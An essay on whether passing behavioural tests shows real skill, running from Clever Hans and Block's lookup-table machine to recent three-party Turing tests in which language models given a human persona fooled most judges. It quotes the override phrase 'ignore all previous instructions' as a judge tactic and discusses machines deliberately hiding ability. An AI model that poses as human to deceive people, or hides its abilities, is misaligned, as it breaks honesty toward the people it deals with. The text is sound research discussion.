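# Does passing a behavioural test, or fooling a discriminator, show that a system has the skill?

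## What passing a test can show about a skill

A behavioural test assesses a system, whether a person, an animal or a machine, by its output alone. Examples include written examinations, most benchmarks for artificial intelligence (fixed sets of questions with known answers), and Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to have a judge converse with a machine. People who set such tests usually care less about the answers than about a target skill, the ability the test is meant to reveal. A system can produce the right output without having that skill, and the best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

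Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, who showed him to large crowds in Germany and never charged admission. Hans tapped out his answers with a hoof. According to Horse Journals' *Clever Hans*, people credited him with adding, multiplying, handling fractions, telling the time and reading German. The psychologist Carl Stumpf led a commission of 13 people that investigated these claims and concluded that the performance involved no tricks. Von Osten was not cheating, but that did not settle whether Hans could calculate.

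Experiments in 1904 showed that the horse Clever Hans usually failed to solve problems unless someone present knew the answer. Oskar Pfungst, who described the experiments in *Clever Hans* (1907), gave Hans the same kinds of problem with a questioner who knew the answer and with nobody present who knew it. When Pfungst showed him cards with numerals, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. To test addition, Hans's owner, von Osten, whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men knew the result.

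Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders and found that the horse answered correctly in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he could not. (Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* gives these figures for questioners who did and did not know the answer, but they come from the blinder trials.) Hans was responding to the questioner's movements. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little without meaning to, and Hans stopped.

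Watching the questioner's head was a shortcut, a way of passing a test that does not use the target skill and that fails when conditions change. The trials with an uninformed questioner were a follow-up test, which is a second test chosen because the skill and the suspected shortcut would produce different results. When the questioner doesn't know the sum, a horse that can add should still answer correctly, but one that waits for a nod should fail.

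A follow-up test also has to distinguish between the two explanations in practice. The first blinders that von Osten agreed to were too small, so in many trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge. Hans was right in 72% of those trials. Von Osten counted them together with the trials in which Hans saw nothing. This made Hans right a little over half the time with his view supposedly blocked, so he appeared not to need visual signs.

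### The odds after a pass

How far a pass should raise anyone's confidence depends on two probabilities. One is the chance that a system with the skill passes. The other is the false pass rate, the probability that a system without the target skill passes. Bayes' rule combines them with the prior odds, that is, the odds that the system has the skill as they stood before the test:

odds of skill after a pass = prior odds × P(pass given skill) ÷ false pass rate

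Suppose a system is as likely as not to have the skill before the test, so the prior odds are 1, and skilled systems pass 95% of the time. If the false pass rate (the share of unskilled systems that pass) is 10%, the odds after a pass are 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 90%. If the false pass rate is 80%, the odds are 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or roughly 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 54%. A pass can therefore be nearly worthless as evidence, even on a test that skilled systems almost always pass, if most unskilled systems pass too.

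Pfungst's addition trials with the horse Hans show that how much a correct answer reveals about a skill depends on the test conditions. Hans could not add, yet he gave the right sum 94% of the time when the questioner knew it, so a correct answer at one of von Osten's shows was almost no evidence that he could add. His rate fell to about 10% when the questioner did not know the sum. If he had kept answering correctly under those conditions, it would have been strong evidence of the skill.

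Repeating the same test gives only limited further evidence of skill. The crowds saw too many right answers for luck to explain, but a shortcut could still explain them. Suppose skilled systems pass a test 95% of the time, half of unskilled systems have a shortcut that works just as often, and the other half guess, with a 10% chance of success. If a system is initially as likely to be skilled as not, one pass raises the probability of skill to 64%. Ten passes in a row raise it to 67%, and more passes can't raise it above two thirds because they don't distinguish skill from the shortcut. Changing the probability further requires a test that skilled systems and those with the shortcut pass at different rates.

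The arithmetic is easy once the false pass rate is known, but that rate is hard to measure. Pfungst could measure it because he could take the cue away and watch the same horse fail. For a new kind of machine, there may be no comparable systems known to lack the skill. Human test-takers may use quite different shortcuts, so their false pass rate may not apply to the machine, though people are tempted to use it.

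### Failure, competence and trying

A system can fail a test and still have the skill. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s for speakers of a language, who know their grammar but still make mistakes. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied it to machines, using the example of a native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing how to conjugate the verb. Tiredness, poor memory or a clumsy answer format can all hide competence.

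Firestone's cases from developmental psychology show how researchers tell a hidden competence from a missing one. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they know nothing of gravity or only that they control their hands poorly. Psychologists therefore measured where babies look, and found that they stare longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, which showed that they expect things to fall. In another case, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language, because chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for spoken English. He still did not acquire the syntax of sign language. His failure is better evidence of a missing competence than any chimpanzee's failure to speak, because the researchers had already removed the most obvious alternative explanation.

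An excuse of this kind lowers the pass rate of skilled systems. In the earlier example, with its 10% false pass rate, a failure cuts the probability of skill from 50% to about 5% if skilled systems pass 95% of the time. If an awkward format means that only half of the skilled systems pass, a failure cuts it to about 36%, which leaves the question open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook on language models that act through software tools, gives the example of a model that cannot reply in the required format but may still assign the higher probability to the right answer.

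The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin address both concerns in their definition of a capability. They say a model has a capability if there are some background conditions, such as a suitable way of phrasing the request, under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. The phrase "some background conditions" allows for competence that a bad prompt hides, and the word "tries" excludes success by coincidence. In their sense, a model tries to add if adding is the best explanation of its output, which implies nothing about will or desire. They offer two checks. The answer should change when the sum changes, say from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, and it should stay the same when only the wording changes. A model told to reply "57" to everything will get 23 + 34 right, but its wrong answer to 24 + 34 will show that it isn't adding.

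By these checks, Hans was not trying to add, because his taps followed the questioner's head and not the numbers. This is awkward for the definition, since a horse that never tries to add also never tries and fails. Harding and Sharadin respond that the fewer outputs count as tries, the less anyone should conclude about the capability. They also accept that no behavioural check can separate two abilities that would produce the same output under all conditions, and they suggest examining what happens inside the model in those cases.

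### Construct validity

The shows of Clever Hans lacked what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The idea comes from testing traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for such models. Of the articles reviewed, 53.4% presented any evidence that the benchmark was valid in this sense. Most defined the ability they set out to measure, but close to half of those definitions were contested.

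Construct validity can be a problem even when a pass is genuine. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A language model may solve those problems by real mathematical reasoning and still go wrong with larger numbers. Its score is misleading if read as a measure of general mathematical ability, which includes the arithmetic that the competition avoids.

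Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, sees some merit in combining tests, since many imperfect measurements of one ability should together be better than any single one. But the result depends on how they are combined, and combining tests does not remove a flaw they share. When Kearns applied the standard statistical technique from human intelligence research to a large set of benchmark scores, the main factor seemed to be little more than a stand-in for model size.

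### Where false passes come from

Three things in particular raise the false pass rate, and they call for different remedies.

One reason a pass can mislead is that the judge sees too little. Many tests rely on a discriminator, a human or machine judge that tries to tell the output of a system, called the generator, from the real thing. A discriminator can reject output only for faults it is able to notice, so a pass doesn't rule out differences it can't notice. Stumpf's commission found no tricks, and Pfungst noticed the involuntary movement of the questioner's head only when he began to watch von Osten as closely as the horse. Automatic scoring can check even less. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed scored at least some answers by exact match, which compares the final answer with a stored one and ignores the working. The remedy is to show the judge more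 or give it more time.

False passes also come from test items that are too similar to the training material. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has already seen all of them with their labels. His perfect score doesn't show whether he could judge a new vase. This can easily happen with language models because they are trained on so much text, and Kearns lists such contamination, where the training data includes the benchmark's questions, among the main reasons to distrust scores. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, describe a test dataset as distinct from the training data, but note that the two may overlap where generalisation is not a priority. Near copies of test items in the training data may produce false passes as readily as exact copies.

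The usual follow-up to a passed test is to try new or altered items. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a standard false-belief puzzle in which Maxi's chocolate moves from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out, and the model must work out where he will look for it. A model may have memorised the answer, the blue cupboard. That answer is wrong if the cupboards have transparent doors, because Maxi can then see the chocolate in the green one.

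Training aimed at the test itself is harder to deal with, because it can defeat even a test with new items and an attentive judge. Carro and colleagues quote Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This happens because the false pass rate depends on the systems taking the test as well as on the test. A judge might catch nine in ten unskilled systems that nobody had prepared for it, a false pass rate of 10%. If developers then repeatedly adjust a system and keep whatever gets past that judge, the 10% rate no longer applies to that system. In adversarial training, a system learns against an opponent that tries to detect its output or make it fail. The same problem arises if that opponent later serves as the examiner.

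Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that a benchmark fails if a system without the target mechanism can satisfy it. Few tests would meet so strict a standard, and they don't need to, because a test that unskilled systems seldom pass is still informative. Kalaitzidis is more convincing in separating this problem from contamination. A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still produce a system fitted to the narrow conditions that the benchmark checks. Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, concludes from Goodhart's law that researchers should stop chasing high scores and study the mechanisms behind the behaviour. That may often be wise, though Pfungst needed only behavioural tests to show that Hans lacked the skill.

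Training for a test can also produce the real skill. Candidates for a driving licence practise mainly to pass the test, and most of them learn to drive, because there is hardly any easier way to pass on a real road with an examiner in the next seat. The result depends on whether there is an easier way to pass than learning the skill, and whether the training is thorough enough for the learner to find it.

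## A table of answers that could pass any conversation test

The surest way to pass a test without the skill is to have every answer ready beforehand. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that could pass the Turing test although it only looks up its replies. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, found an earlier version of Block's idea in a 1956 remark by the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. They noted that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without matching what people ordinarily mean by the word.

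### Block's machine

Block knew of ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords such as "father" and asking about them. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block did not want his argument to depend on a gullible judge, so he dropped the judge's verdict and considered a stricter definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He wrote "capacity" because a person who is paralysed, or who plays dumb, can still be intelligent.

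Block then fixed the length of the conversation at an hour. People can type only so many characters in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. In some of them, everything that one party types is a sensible reply to what came before. A large and clever team could in principle list all of these, perhaps by asking each time what his imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

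The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. A smaller version stores a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might type at each point.

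This machine has a sensible reply to everything, so it meets the definition. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because it only matches text against a list. If he is right, a system can pass the test without being intelligent, and a longer test would not help, since a longer list could pass it. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism.

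Block held that a machine able to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, however it acquired it. This was his reply to the objection that no machine could count as intelligent because all machines are programmed by people. But when the table produces a pun, some programmer has already thought of that exact pun. Block compared the table machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play chess. Psychologism also allows for minds that work differently from human ones. Block would have counted Martians with quite different mental processes as intelligent, as long as those processes were rich enough.

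McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, imagined starting with a program that models a human mind and automatically converting it into a table, much as software engineers optimise code. Anyone who thinks the original program has mental states would then have trouble explaining why the table has none. This makes Block's verdict that the table is unintelligent less certain for a table made this way. The argument has less force against a table that came about by cosmic accident, which Block also considered and judged unintelligent.

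### The size of the table

By Shannon's estimate, English text carries about one bit of information per character. Given the text so far, the next character is on average about as uncertain as a coin toss, so the number of plausible texts roughly doubles with each character:

number of plausible texts of n characters ≈ 2ⁿ

If the judge types 500 characters, about 100 words, there are some 2⁵⁰⁰ plausible texts, or about 10¹⁵⁰. Only the judge's characters count, because the table needs just one reply to each thing the judge might type. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. With one reply stored on every atom, the table could cover only about 266 characters of the judge's typing, and covering 500 would take about 10⁷⁰ times as many atoms.

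A judge may also type unlikely things, so less generous assumptions give much larger tables, all far too big to build. Block mentioned 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for an hour-long test. McDermott allowed messages of up to 500 characters, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words, and found about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at a single point in the conversation. Over 50 exchanges, that multiplies to roughly 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, though McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites 10²²²⁷⁸ from a later version.

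This did not trouble Block, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if it gives the wrong answer in any conceivable case. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, in which case the table could fit inside a head. Shieber replied that, under current physics, a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely matter divides.

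### Shieber's reply

Shieber accepted that the table is logically possible and asked how long a test it could survive in the actual universe. He supposed that every cube of space with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres could hold one bit, which is far more than physics seems to allow. The whole universe could then store at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. At one bit per character, the longest conversation that a table could cover is the base-2 logarithm of its storage:

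log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 670 characters, or about 140 words

That is less than a minute of ordinary speech. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of bits the universe could hold. Even if that number were 10¹²⁰⁰, a thousand orders of magnitude larger, the limit would rise only to about 4,000 characters, or less than five minutes of speech.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowered the limit further by accounting for the time signals take to travel. A reply stored in a distant galaxy would arrive too late, which cuts the longest possible test to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, could pass a test of 5.6 seconds. By the same formula, a one-terabyte drive could cover about 43 characters, or eight or nine words.

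The argument so far has a gap, because a judge sees only a few conversations, and a table that held just those would be tiny. To close it, Shieber borrowed the interactive proof from computer science, in which a questioner sets random challenges that someone without the claimed knowledge or ability would eventually fail. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly to at most half of all possible sequences of remarks. The probability that it replies sensibly to more than three quarters of k randomly chosen sequences is then below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A table that covered only half of the possibilities would hardly be easier to build than a full one, since shortening the conversations by a single character would shrink the full table at least as much.

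A conversation test can rule out a table of stored answers only if the machine's makers can't predict the questions. A judge who keeps to topics the machine handles well will get an impressive transcript that proves very little, which Shieber compared to a rigged product demonstration. Passing an unrestricted test, however, is overwhelming evidence that the machine is not a table, because a few minutes of free questioning would expose any table that could exist. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) compares a system that reasons with one that looks up answers and writes that "no behavioral test can tell them apart". That is true only if we include imaginary tables that could not exist.

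### Good evidence without proof

The philosopher James Moor had long defended the Turing test as a source of inductive evidence. He held that a pass in a rigorous test gives good reason to think a machine intelligent, though later findings could overturn that judgement, such as the discovery that a hidden person had been operating the machine by remote control. Douglas Stalker, also a philosopher, objected that a better explanation for a pass was that the machine was following a computational procedure. But this explanation competes with intelligence only if the procedure is too simple to amount to intelligence. Block's table was the clearest example of such a procedure, and Shieber's calculation rules it out for real machines.

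The strength of the evidence depends on how the test is run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the length of the questioning, the skill of the judge and the number of separate sessions among the relevant factors. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who defended the test, thought even a short conversation could be very demanding. In his essay *Can Machines Think?* (2004, first published in 1985), he argued that people underestimate the test by orders of magnitude.

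One of his examples came from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A committee denies a group a parade permit "because they advocated violence", or "because they feared violence". "They" means the group in the first sentence and the committee in the second, though the grammar is the same. To tell which, a reader has to know something about committees, parades and politics. A judge can draw on any of this knowledge without warning, so a few questions test much more knowledge than they mention.

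Dennett compared this to a quick test for a great city. A city passes if a visitor on a random day can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. A city can be great without these things, but one that offers them all will almost certainly offer much else. However, a small town that knew the list could arrange for those few things and nothing more. For the same reason, as *The flawed Turing test* argues, a good conversation from a system built to track rats would be more impressive than one from a system designed to pass. Dennett also thought it unlikely that any computer would ever pass the test, but language models have since passed five-minute versions.

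### What survives of Block's argument

Unless the table itself is intelligent, Block is right that intelligence cannot simply be the capacity to reply sensibly. Turing may not have disagreed. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he said in a 1952 radio broadcast that he did not want to define thinking and saw no need to agree on a definition.

Dennett proposed to rescue the definition by adding that the machine must avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. He was right, but the concession does little to weaken the case for the test, because Shieber's calculation shows that a judge can check this condition from outside by talking to the machine for long enough.

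Machines that are neither tables nor intelligent are harder to rule out, and Shieber did not claim to have done so. Block suggested a hybrid that combines a small number of conversation trees with tricks like ELIZA's. It would not need to be perfect to pass, since real people get bored, misread questions and ramble.

McDermott doubted that tricks could shrink the table enough to make it practical. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." A pure table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given, while a program can store the name and use a single branch for all of them. This saves a lot of space, but cutting 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries to a practical number would require the programmer to deal with syntax, meaning and the way conversations move between topics. McDermott argued that a programmer who got that far would be doing serious research in artificial intelligence.

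He was right to ask for more than a vague appeal to tricks. But the fact that no one has found such tricks is weak evidence that none exist, especially when developers can train a system automatically without thinking of each trick themselves. Shieber's argument removes pure tables from the false pass rate in the odds formula, but we still need experiments to find out how often compact systems without the skill would pass.

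### The Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room is often mentioned together with Block's machine, but it supports a different claim. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to put together answers that look like a native speaker's, without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that running a program does not make a computer understand Chinese either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks in the room.

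Block's machine is unintelligent because its processing is trivial. The rule book in Searle's room can be any program, including a perfect model of how a Chinese speaker reasons. Searle grants the room every conversational ability and denies only that it understands. Block, by contrast, thought that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent.

The best-known response is the systems reply. Its defenders concede that the man does not understand Chinese, but argue that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the symbols and his notes, and that the system as a whole may understand. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would contain the entire system and still not understand a word. Defenders can say that his head would then hold a second set of thoughts, in Chinese, to which his English-speaking self has no access.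 Searle thought they were assuming what they needed to prove, since the only reason to believe in the second set is that the answers are good.

Testing the room cannot settle this dispute, because both sides expect it to give the same answers. The argument therefore has no bearing on whether a machine can translate a contract or explain a joke. It matters if the skill in question is understanding in Searle's sense, and no behavioural test will show whether a machine has that.

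### Harder tests

Other critics looked for questions that would expose a machine more reliably. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French described questions he called subcognitive, which depend on associations that people pick up without noticing. A judge might ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" for a glamorous film star. People have never seen these words, but their ratings tend to agree. The judge could survey a group of people beforehand and compare the machine's ratings with theirs. French thought only something that had lived a human life could match them.

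French thought that subcognitive questions made the test too narrow. He compared it to a test for flight devised by islanders who have only ever seen seagulls, and who count something as flying only if it moves like a seagull on a radar screen, so aeroplanes and bats would fail. Subcognitive questions are a good way to catch an impostor but a poor way to find out whether a machine can think, since an intelligent machine with a different history might well give odd answers. They may also be less reliable than French expected, because a system trained on enough human writing could pick up many of the same associations without having lived.

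In the Total Turing Test, proposed by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, a robot has to do everything that people can do with objects and other people, and people must be unable to tell it from a real person. It would have to recognise a cup and pick it up as well as talk about it. Harnad included these abilities because he thought words get their meaning partly from this kind of contact with things. He also thought that Searle's Chinese Room argument wouldn't apply to such a robot, because Searle can follow a program's rules by hand but can't do the work of a camera or an eye by shuffling symbols. Searle, who had considered robots too, replied that a man inside one would merely receive more symbols.

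Block's argument also applies in principle to robots. He pointed out that an intelligent creature could have senses of limited resolution, so its possible experiences in a given time would be finite and a table could cover them. In practice that table would be far larger than the one for conversation, which makes a robot test even harder to pass by memorising. McDermott noted that the table might have to anticipate everything nearby, even a jet passing overhead. A robot test is also easier to fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as a clumsy hand, so it is a sensible follow-up to a conversation only when the target skill includes acting in the physical world.

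## Language models in Turing's imitation game

Turing's test grew out of a party game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often. He offered this as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?" because he thought it absurd to answer that question by surveying how people use the words "machine" and "think".

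Researchers now usually play a simpler version, in which a person and a machine both claim to be human and the judge tries to pick the person. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Some later organisers used his forecast as a pass mark, so a machine passes if judges fail to identify it at least 30% of the time.

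Turing imagined the interrogator asking for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. His machine pauses for about 30 seconds and then gives a sum that is 100 too low. He expected a machine to make such mistakes on purpose because perfect arithmetic would give it away, so even in his version of the game a machine sometimes had to hide an ability in order to pass.

### Characters who know very little

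A program can avoid difficult questions by playing a character who isn't expected to answer them. ELIZA, the imitation psychiatrist that worried Block, did this in the 1960s. Its inventor, Weizenbaum (1967), explained in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that he chose a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking.

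The chatbot Eugene Goostman played a 13-year-old boy who spoke English as a second language. At an event at the Royal Society in London in June 2014, it fooled 33% of the judges, and the organisers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) printed some of the conversations. When a judge asked how heavy it was, Goostman replied that its grandfather had taught it not to give out information about itself. The judge, an expert on robotics, took it for a human. Another judge decided that Goostman was a teenager whose first language was not English, and that the man in the other chat window was a machine.

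The scoring also helped Goostman. Judges could answer "unsure", which Warwick and Shah counted as a failure to identify the machine. At the same event, a technical fault left another chatbot, Cleverbot, silent, and its judge marked it "unsure". Warwick and Shah pointed out that under these rules a machine could pass by being switched off. They concluded that a pass shows some ability to communicate and has nothing to do with human-level intelligence. But the false pass rate under such rules could be very high, so Goostman's result was weak evidence even of the ability to communicate.

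### Three parties and five minutes

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much stricter test. They released their first results in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), added a longer version of the experiment.

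The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human being judged. The judge chatted with the human and the machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to choose which was the human, with no "unsure" option. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

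The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a version of ELIZA. The basic instructions told all the language models that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. The models also received recent news and other facts that the human players would know. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had a persona prompt, which told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang. In Jones and Bergen's wording, the character had no expansive knowledge of the world. Like Goostman's character, this one gave the machine an excuse for not knowing things.

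The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| System | Both groups | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

ELIZA served as a control. If the judges had been guessing, every system would have won about half its games, and a 50% score would have meant nothing. ELIZA's 23% shows that most judges could recognise a weak machine. The old 30% mark was also low, since ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three points of it on Prolific.

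Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. That criterion is easier to meet in a small experiment, where chance can hide a real difference. On Prolific, GPT-4.5 without the persona lost 44 of its 76 games and still passed. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of 108 games among the undergraduates, which is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half its games in both groups, so its result doesn't depend on this criterion.

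Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. Judges who saw no difference would be right about half the time. Reversing every verdict would have made these judges right 73% of the time, so they noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and the real people but misread it. Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that the game measures how well a player fits the judge's idea of a person, or departs from the judge's idea of an AI. They add that the human players might have done equally well if told to act like a 19-year-old who uses slang.

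In the longer version, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games of 15 minutes each, and nobody could stop early. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. A typical conversation now had 22 messages. Shieber's calculations had already ruled out a table of stored answers in a test this long. The result also makes it unlikely that the models passed the shorter test only because the judges ran out of time.

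### The questions that worked

Most judges did not ask the kind of question that Turing had in mind. In 61% of the five-minute games they made small talk about the other player's day, job or other personal details, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked directly whether the other player was human. Only 12% of games included questions of knowledge or reasoning.

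Judges did best when they behaved strangely, for instance by typing nonsense, or used a jailbreak, a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model abandon its orders, but few tried either. Questions about the weather or human experience worked worst, perhaps because the models were trained on so much text about what it is like to fall in love or feel the wind. Jones and Bergen caution that the judges who used the best methods may simply have been better judges. The undergraduates, for example, asked more questions about logic and mathematics than the Prolific group, but they were also more accurate with almost every other approach.

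When judges explained their choices, they mostly mentioned the other player's writing style or the flow of the conversation. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who decided a player was human because the player didn't know something an AI should know. Other judges chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Both groups took a lack of ability or good manners as a sign of a human, so a machine could lose by showing more intelligence.

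### Longer tests and better judges

Critics have argued that a more demanding test would give a different result. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) objected that the players in the five-minute games wrote only about four messages each and switched between two roles, which may have confused them. Nobody checked that the players understood the instructions, and the judges earned nothing extra for a correct answer. The judges were wrong about ELIZA almost a quarter of the time, which Rahimov and colleagues took as a sign of a problem with the set-up.

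They compared two tests of their own. In the simple one, a judge talked to a single partner for two minutes and then said whether it was human. In the stricter one, the judge passed a short quiz on the instructions, then talked to a person and a machine for five minutes. The judge and the person worked together, and if the judge was right, each earned a 50-cent bonus that doubled their pay. Judges identified a machine prompted to act human in 18 of 41 simple tests (44%) and 22 of 31 strict ones (71%).

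This shows that the details of a test matter, but Rahimov and colleagues changed several at once, so it doesn't show which ones. They used only Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one four-hundredth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the LLaMa that passed in San Diego. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how stronger models would do with well-paid judges. They also mention an experiment with no time limit in which judges recognised GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, 97% of the time. They attribute this to the longer conversations, but the 15-minute games in San Diego suggest that the choice of model and prompt mattered too.

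Experience might not help judges much. Jones and Bergen found no reliable link between judges' accuracy and their age, knowledge of language models or use of chatbots. But they did not recruit experts or let judges practise and learn from their mistakes. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, tried both in a different set of tests. Their 33 AI experts were better than other judges at recognising machines' answers, but not people's. Telling ordinary judges after each practice trial whether they had been right led to only small gains, which could have been due to chance.

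Paid experts with an hour for each conversation might still be able to tell today's models from humans, but nobody has yet run that test. If the experts succeeded, it would show that the models can't keep up the imitation for an hour, which could be because their reasoning fails or only because a habit of style gives them away. The five-minute and 15-minute results would still be evidence about ordinary people in short conversations, where deception by machines is most likely to matter. Jones makes this point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, where he warns people to be less confident that a stranger online is human.

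### A detector that the persona did not fool

The conversations may have contained traces of the machine that the judges missed. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), including Jones, gave automatic judges 557 pairs of the longer conversations from the five-minute experiment. The automatic judges had to say which conversation in each pair was between two humans.

GPTZero, a commercial AI-writing detector, got 89% of the pairs right when given only the messages from the two players being judged. The human judges of the same games were right 55% of the time. GPTZero relies partly on how predictable each word is to a language model. Language models tend to choose more predictable words than people do, a difference that a reader would find hard to notice over a few short messages.

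Hager and colleagues found that human judges' accuracy fell from 69% to 40% when the machine had a persona. Two language models that read the transcripts as judges also did much worse, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping from 96% to 59% and GPT-5.5 from 93% to 58%. GPTZero did about equally well with and without the persona. A persona changes what a model talks about and how casual it sounds, but apparently does not make its words unpredictable enough to fool GPTZero.

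ELIZA produced the opposite result. Both language models recognised it every time, but GPTZero got only 59% of those pairs right, not far above chance. ELIZA's replies are obviously mechanical to a reader, but they don't have the word statistics of a language model. GPTZero had therefore learned a shortcut, recognising text from language models, which is unreliable for detecting other kinds of machine.

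The comparison between GPTZero and the human judges is imperfect because each had advantages. GPTZero read finished conversations with no time limit, while the judges had to think of questions and type them. But the judges could choose what to ask. GPTZero was right 89% of the time when choosing between two conversations, and 77% of the time when labelling one at a time. Not every statistical detector works, however. DetectGPT, an open-source program that also uses word probabilities, scored 46%, slightly worse than chance.

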